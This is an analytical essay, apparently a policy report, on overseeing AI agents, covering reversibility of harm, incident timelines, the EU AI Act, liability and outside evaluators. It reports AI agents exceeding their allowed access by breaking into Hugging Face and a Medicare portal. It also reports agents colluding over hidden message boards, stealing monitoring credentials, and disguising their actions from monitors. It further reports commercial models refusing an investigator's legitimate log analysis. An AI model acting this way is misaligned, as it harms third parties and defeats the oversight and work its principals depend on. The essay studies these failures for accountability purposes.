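If the agent instead posts the client's income on a public web page, the harm becomes irreversible when a stranger copies it. Suppose this takes 30 minutes on average and is equally likely at any moment. The chance that nobody has copied the page after t minutes is e^(−t/30), which is 85% after five minutes, 14% after an hour and 2% after two hours. A leaked password is less serious because the bank can cancel it even after someone has read it, so R is the time until someone uses it.

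For a completed payment, R depends on who received it. A regular supplier will probably return a mistaken payment even weeks later, but a thief may move the money on within minutes, before an analyst has opened the alert. A bank that needs an hour to detect and stop a problem can recover the file, will probably fail to contain the secret, and may or may not get the money back.

The bank can also make R longer instead of watching faster. It could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep deleted files where agents can't erase them, and delay payments to new recipients until the next morning. Honest customers would wait longer, but the bank wouldn't need more reviewers. If R is close to zero and the bank can't extend it, only approval before the action will work.

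Stopping an agent can also cause harm. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) objects that the Act requires a stop button as if halting were straightforward, although an agent may have no clearly defined "safe state" to return to. If the bank stops an agent after it has closed a customer's old account but before it has opened the new one, the customer has no account. S should therefore include the time needed to finish or reverse a half-done task.

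### Four incidents

Gardhouse and Oueslati write that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In March 2026 Meta's internal agent exposed data, an incident that Srikumar and Nguyen mention. In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

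In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Hugging Face gave its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' conduct in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

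| Incident and when the act began | When it was noticed, and by whom | When it was stopped | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro: December 2025 | Gardhouse and Oueslati give no time or observer | The outage lasted 13 hours | The outage ended, but users could not recover the lost time |
| Meta's internal agent: March 2026 | After two hours; Srikumar and Nguyen don't identify who noticed | Apparently when someone noticed | Meta could close access, but not undo any reading or copying |
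| Medicare portal: 19 June 2026, about 4–5 a.m. Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August; the Australian agency read OpenAI's email on 11 September | No sign that anyone intervened during the act; OpenAI found no continuing access | The agency could repair the flaw, but the agent had already read non-public files |
| Hugging Face: 11 July 2026, 04:38 UTC | Hugging Face, by 16 July; an alert reached OpenAI on 19 July, and it found the connection on 20 July | Activity had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July | Hugging Face replaced credentials and rebuilt machines, but the agents had copied four private code repositories |

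The cause of the AWS outage is less clear than its length. Gardhouse and Oueslati blame the agent, but they give neither Amazon's explanation nor Kiro's permissions, so their account doesn't establish whether the agent, its settings or a member of staff was mainly at fault. If the agent did delete the environment, a required check before the deletion could have prevented it, while a faster alarm would probably have helped only with the repair.

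### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had warnings more than six weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that some agents had accessed the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

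The agents' activity brought down a shared service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled credentials and made repairs, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not yet understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

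Detection came before the worst harm, but nobody used it to stop the tests for good. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack, and agents did so even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then.

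METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of what staff knew comes from the company. The timeline OpenAI published is unflattering, even though the company had good reason to describe its staff's mistakes gently.

### Twenty-six minutes and forty-four hours

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. Within 26 minutes, they had posted credentials for Hugging Face's systems where other agents could use them. They downloaded its private source code about 44 hours after the start. OpenAI's security alert came more than eight days after the start, too late to prevent the posting or the download.

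OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. Staff who are paged are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if the monitor had noticed the first theft immediately, a response that took the full hour would have been too slow to keep the credentials from other agents, but it would have left plenty of time to save the source code.

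The events of 19 July show how much stopping agents quickly matters. The alert came at 12:03, but responders didn't begin to stop the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. A pause within an hour of the alert should have prevented that. Stopping every copy of the models took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt a whole class of tests at once.

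The company also claims that its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have met the time condition easily. But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. A page helps only if someone acts on it, which didn't happen on 27 June.

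The agents could also interfere with the evidence. METR found that an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the cases were small. In Global Security Mag, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs recommends keeping the monitoring system separate from the environment where agents work. Otherwise, an agent may learn which actions trigger an alarm and avoid them. This advice seems sensible given the theft of the monitoring tool's credentials.

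Hugging Face was better at detecting its intrusion, but not good enough to protect its code. Its automated system, which used a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, which had spread through the company's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

When the company investigated the attack, commercial AI models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A false alarm by one company's safeguards can therefore slow another company's response to an attack unless that company has a suitable model ready.

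### Twelve weeks at Medicare

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare incident to research medical spending during an internal test. When the agent couldn't obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and went beyond what it was allowed to access there. The intrusion seems to have taken about an hour, but the Australian agency responsible for Medicare, Services Australia, needed 88 days to learn of it and confirm the flaw:

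- OpenAI needed 54 days to find the incident, in a retrospective review of what it called "billions" of test and training runs.
- It took another 29 days to notify Services Australia.
- Services Australia needed about five more days to read the email and confirm the flaw.

OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

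Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had read patients' records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that three other Australian agencies may also have been affected. The known harm was small, but the flaw remained open to others. For 29 of the days it was open, OpenAI knew about the incident and Services Australia did not. Notifying the victim quickly is therefore part of stopping the harm, even after the agent has finished.

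### Harm before release

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents weaken the case for approval at release, because both happened during internal work. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. A regulator that examined only models intended for release would not have seen that prototype. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) likewise says that the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation.

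Supporters of approval can reply that it should come earlier, as it would under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A regulator could also require approval before a dangerous test. The decision to resume testing on 7 July was a natural point to require it. Someone outside the team could have asked whether the agents could still reach the internet and what they had been writing to one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but they belonged to far fewer experiments, so reviewing each experiment would have been feasible.

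OpenAI has since adopted something similar, adding approval as part of its response to a failure of oversight. It now decides separately for each kind of work whether the affected models may run again, and it requires restricted networks, monitoring and review.

Requiring approval earlier also has a problem, because approval depends on the kind of testing that caused this harm. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability to attack computer systems. If a regulator demanded better evidence, laboratories would probably run more tests like this. They would need to use environments that agents can't leave, but OpenAI had thought its own environment was secure.

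### Missing oversight or slow oversight

The long delays are just as awkward for advocates of runtime oversight, whose best reply is that much of the oversight they recommend was missing. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work, not on research tests. The agents at Hugging Face also ran without the automated reviewer that OpenAI offers with Codex. In preliminary experiments, that reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

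This reply explains what happened in July better than it explains the earlier warnings. On 27 June a tool detected suspicious activity and people investigated it, so there was oversight, but it led to the wrong decision. More sensors would not have corrected that. A rule requiring staff to stop the test unless they could show it was safe might have. Such a rule would have applied the same burden of proof that supporters of approval want at release.

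The reply also does not help Services Australia, which had no control over how OpenAI supervised its agents. An organisation can approve and monitor all its own agents and still be harmed by another company's. It needs to secure its own systems, and it needs the other company to tell it promptly when something has gone wrong.

### Learning from incidents

Eric Capuano, who directs security operations at Black Hills Information Security, argues in Global Security Mag that tests before deployment show what a model does in a laboratory, while defenders need to know what agents do in the field. He wants companies to be required to report security incidents that agents cause, with enough technical detail for others to build detection tools. With ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data, "we learned from incident writeups", he says, not from pre-release testing.

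The Hugging Face case supports him. The company published its disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and the two companies compared their evidence and established the connection within a day. OpenAI also used the incident to build a new test of whether a model tends to break into systems outside its task. Incident reports can therefore improve the tests that Capuano considers less useful.

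But a report comes too late to help the first victim. That may be acceptable for ransomware, which strikes many organisations in similar ways, and for agents that repeat a mistake because they run on the same model. It is less acceptable for a single catastrophe, which might leave nobody to learn from it. Besides relying on reports, Capuano would require human approval whenever an agent writes or deletes data, moves money or touches a live system, until the organisation has enough experience to drop the requirement.

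Reports are also only as good as the investigation behind them. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Its own review shows how difficult this is when the company decides whom to admit. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their text. METR writes that it disclosed any removal that mattered to its conclusions. However, the researchers acknowledge that the risk that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their editing decisions.

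A legal duty to report would partly solve that problem, because a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by refusing to invite anyone. But OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching its own records, and a company that expects legal consequences for whatever it finds may search less thoroughly. A reporting law would therefore also need to require companies to search for incidents.

A deadline for notifying victims would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to notify them within 72 hours of discovering an incident, Services Australia would have received the email by about 15 August instead of 10 September, but the 54 days before discovery would have been the same. OpenAI would also have needed to send the notice somewhere better than a public inbox, since the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI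 sent its email.

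## Who pays for oversight and who answers when it fails

Suppose one of the 3,000 applicants on the bank's busy Monday is a thief using a stolen identity, and the agent opens an account in the victim's name. The thief runs up an overdraft and moves other stolen money through the account. When the victim complains two months later, the agent instance that made the mistake no longer exists, and the remaining evidence is spread across three organisations.

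### One account, three organisations

| | Evidence it holds | How it could have stopped the agent | Whom it mainly answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The application, the account records and the permissions it gave the agent | Withhold a permission, require a review or pause the agent | Its regulator, its customers and the victim |
| Vendor | The agent's instructions and the sequence of tool calls | Block the action or switch off the product | The bank, under their contract |
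| Laboratory | The text that went through the model and the results of its tests | Cut off the vendor's access to the model | The vendor, under their contract |

The bank will usually have to answer first. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that a company keeps all its legal duties when it delegates work to an agent. If the law requires the bank to verify its customers' identities, it can't excuse itself by saying that software did the checking. This seems fair, because the bank decided what the agent could do without a person's approval.

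The bank may then try to recover its losses from the vendor, and the vendor from the laboratory. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how anyone would distinguish a fault in the model from a mistake by the company deploying it. One way would be to rerun the same application a hundred times. If the agent opened the account in 95 of the runs, the bank could change the instructions and see whether the error went away. If it opened the account in only three, nobody could say much about the cause. The bank would need the vendor's instructions and the exact version of the model, which the laboratory may have retired by then.

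The victim has no contract with any of the three. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU AI Act gives citizens no right to sue under it, although they can use other EU laws. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but this victim's loss is mostly financial. The victim's best claim is therefore probably against the bank, under ordinary banking, data protection or negligence law.

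Public authorities can also sue a laboratory. In November California filed suit against OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case is about agents OpenAI ran itself, so a ruling might do little to settle how a bank, a vendor and a laboratory should share the blame.

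### The duties in the EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The bank's agent pulls credit histories, so its classification would depend on whether it judges applicants' credit or only confirms who they are. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

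If the agent is high-risk, the vendor is its provider and the bank is its deployer. But if the vendor sold a general office assistant and the bank turned it into a credit assessor, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would then have to give the bank documentation, information about known failure modes and some technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk use.

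The main duties for overseeing the agent are in three articles.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The text reproduced by activemind.legal also requires that they can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness probably won't do much to prevent this in someone approving their fiftieth request of the day.

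The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, so the vendor's record of tool calls might fall outside this duty.

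Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after sale, including data from deployers. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. A provider that sells the same agent to fifty banks could spot a fraud that each bank has seen only once, if the banks report it.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the Act's monitoring duty. This avoids duplication, but how well the institution monitors its agents then depends on rules written mainly for other purposes.

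These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The victim of a wrongly opened account today therefore can't claim that anyone has breached them. Laboratories whose models pose "systemic risk" must already assess and reduce it. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, which gives independent evaluators a role in the assessment. Its 24 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

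The Act also relies less on approval than many people assume. Providers do not need a regulator's approval before selling a system. In most cases they classify their own products, decide which duties apply and assess whether they have met them.

### Where the Act does not fit agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati conclude that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. The provider must specify how people should oversee the agent, but *Regulating AI Agents*, which Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote with the law professor Noam Kolt, argues that the Act does not clearly require the deployer to carry out those measures. This is their most important finding for the bank. The bank is closest to the agent's actions, so the gap would be serious.

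Article 26 gives some support to a stricter reading. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to imply that the deployer will implement them. A court or the Commission could settle the question, but until then a bank looking for the cheapest way to comply has an argument for doing little.

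The Act also divides responsibility in ways that suit agents poorly. The vendor needs detailed knowledge of the model to help the bank detect failures, but the laboratory doesn't have to disclose enough for this. Companies have to report a serious incident only if someone can establish a causal link to the system or model, which is difficult when a model, a tool and a setting combined to cause the harm. It also isn't clear who, if anyone, has to deal with harm from interactions between agents, although the code of practice recognises the risk.

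Some of the other criticisms apply more to open-ended agents than to the bank's. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act's accuracy requirement assumes there is a right answer, citing an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The bank agent's task usually has a right answer, because the applicant either is or isn't the person named on the form. An agent that runs errands across someone's email, calendar and bank account fits the requirement much less well.

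Kaptein and colleagues are more optimistic about human oversight. They think Article 14 envisages exactly this kind of system, in which a person approves or rejects an action and the software logs the decision. But they add that it works only if the software is good at deciding when to ask for approval. Like Gardhouse and Oueslati, they want the law to pay more attention to the systems behind the human decision, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to.

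In the comments on *Article 14 at runtime*, Remy Wehrung replies that the AI Act was never meant to work alone. Data protection law limits what an agent may do with personal data, the Cyber Resilience Act requires secure development, and financial firms have their own rules on operational resilience. These laws address some of the gaps, but when several overlap, a victim may still not know which one applies or which regulator to call.

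Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that explicitly cover agents, and guidance from the EU's AI Office, to close the gaps. The standards are due in late 2026, and their delay was a main reason for postponing the duties. Until then, the bank can at least prepare its evidence. IAPP warns that many companies would offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A company should instead be able to show the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

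### Audits, an accord and supervisors in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the bank's duties would come mainly from existing financial regulation. Chandrasekhar and colleagues write that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, and the federal banking agencies increasingly expect firms to address unauthorised actions, mishandled data and inadequate supervision. They advise treating an agent somewhat like an employee, by distinguishing what it can access from what it is authorised to do and testing whether it defers to human approval under pressure. They also advise restricting, retraining, suspending or retiring an agent that exceeds its authority.

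This advice is sensible, but it comes from lawyers. The banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excluded agentic AI, so a bank might not learn what its supervisor thinks it should have done until after a failure.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. An audit could show whether a developer followed its procedures and investigated its alerts, such as the one OpenAI staff dismissed in June. It would not stop an agent in time, and the bank and its vendor would probably be too small as AI developers for the law to cover them.

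At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI describes this as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. The quoted wording leaves open the important questions of who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens after a bad report, so a company can comply with it while settling all three in its own favour.

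### Judging one's own work

A company that builds the agent, the automated check and the tests of that check can make the same mistake in all three. If its engineers don't think of leaking data through a calendar invitation as dangerous, they probably won't train the check to block it or include it in the tests. The check can then get an excellent score and still let the leak through, even if nobody was dishonest.

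Claude Code's auto mode performed very differently depending on who designed the test. Its classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment but missed most of the overreach in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous cases. A bank that had read only Anthropic's results would have trusted the classifier too much.

Outside reviewers can also find weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what an Anthropic risk report said about automated research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had cooperated with the review, so a company can sometimes tolerate unwelcome findings from a reviewer it has let in.

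The same problem arises with products that check agents. Wehrung argues that if deployers can't inspect the tools that judge their agents, oversight only moves the secrecy from the model to the monitor. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool of this kind, agrees and wants developers to publish the code. Published code would show the bank how a rule works, but it would reveal much less about a check that is itself a large model, so the bank would have to test that model on its own cases.

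### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 12 September by promising the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon after endorsed "editorial independence".

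The negotiations were less generous. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By late November the two companies had made these arrangements:

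| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator does or can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of internal risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
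| Anthropic: Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold some information |
| OpenAI: METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
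| OpenAI: Transluce | Spends six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models and monitors training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge in METR's case. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights.

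OpenAI has carried out only part of its pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they can't see staff messages on Slack and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That matters because some of the worst failures before the Hugging Face breach were decisions by staff, which test results wouldn't reveal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams.

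Access is less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the remaining staff may now hesitate to volunteer bad news.

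In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If METR's six staff did nothing but read agents' decisions, at one a minute each, they could read about 58,000 a month, or one in 17,000 of those that Anthropic's monitor analysed in August. They can do much more by testing the monitor, since a few hundred planted cases can reveal a high miss rate. Six people can therefore check some of the laboratory's most important claims, but not everything it does.

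### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

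Nonprofits in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own money. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluation work, although laboratories have given it access and free use of their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR needs access to do its work, so a laboratory can still pressure it by threatening to withdraw that access.

OpenAI described its earlier terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to Stan Ventures' summary, assessors receive money or subsidised computing, and the payment never depends on the result. That rule prevents a direct bribe, but an assessor who wants another contract next year still has a reason to soften its criticism.

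Lorica compares this with the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. But manufacturers pay for those tests too, so the source of the money can't be the whole problem. Whether the company can choose a lenient tester probably matters more. A public body could remove that choice by charging every laboratory a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

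### What each source of money would neglect

Each way of funding oversight leaves out the losses that the payer doesn't bear.

| Source of money | What it would probably fund well | What it would probably neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Fees on developers | Tests of models and the staff to run them | The tools and permissions each deployer adds |
| Deployers' compliance budgets | Checks for mistakes that cost the deployer money | Losses to outsiders |
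| Insurance | Frequent, measurable losses | Rare disasters and losses above the policy limit |
| Public budgets | Risks to people with no contract or market power | Specialist pay and daily checks inside companies |

Suppose a bank, as the deployer, pays to review the account applications its software flags. Each review costs $2, one in 1,000 flagged applications is fraudulent, and reviewers catch half of those. The bank therefore spends $4,000 on reviews for each fraud it catches, so review is worthwhile if a wrongly opened account costs more than that. If such an account costs $10,000, but the bank bears only $3,000 and identity-theft victims and other banks bear the rest, the bank will save money by skipping review even though society loses. Making the bank liable for the whole $10,000 would correct this without anyone having to tell it how many reviewers to hire. Liability would work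 less well against a vendor with few assets, which might go bankrupt instead of paying.

Charging fees to the laboratories would be practical because there are few of them and each model serves many deployers. A fee of $1 million for each of 30 models a year would raise $30 million, three times CAISSI's current budget. For comparison, Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year in the Accenture deal. The laboratories would probably lobby to keep the fee low, and an agency that depended on fees might hesitate to block models from the laboratories that paid them. A fixed levy, due whether or not the agency approved any models, would reduce that risk.

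Insurers could require good logs and charge less to companies that keep them. However, Lorica doubts that insurers can price risks with so little history, and pricing is harder when agents share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If one flaw in a shared model hits all the banks at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is the same, but many insurers couldn't survive the bad year. They would cap or exclude such losses, and then they would have little reason to prevent them.

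Public budgets are the only source of funding meant to protect people who have no say, such as the victim of the stolen identity. But governments have trouble paying for the necessary skills. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. Leading AI companies pay senior experts in Europe up to $422,000, and sometimes far more, before shares. In late 2025 the AI Office had 125 staff for all its work, and it is unclear how it will get the computing power to test frontier models.

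It would be sensible for laboratories to fund the tests of their models through a levy, with someone else choosing the testers, and for deployers to pay for monitoring their own agents and bear the full cost of mistakes. Governments would still need to pay for enough experts to tell whether laboratories and deployers were doing their jobs.

### Regulators with agents of their own

Regulators who can't hire enough people may use agents instead. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, using a billion rows of data a day. The FCA also plans to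 use generative AI to speed up authorisations, so software may soon help with approval as well as oversight.

An agent can read far more than any team of inspectors, but the FCA will still need staff. If the agent wrongly flagged one row in a million, it would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Clearing them at ten minutes each would take about 21 people working full time.

The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often lacked key details, were wrong or sounded too confident.

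A regulator's agent may also run on the same model as the agents it supervises. If that model misreads a new kind of forged passport, the bank's agent could open the account and the regulator's agent could miss the mistake. The FCA could reduce this risk by using a different model and having people check a random sample of the cases its agent passed. It would also need to log its agent's decisions, because a firm will want to know why the agent flagged it for investigation.
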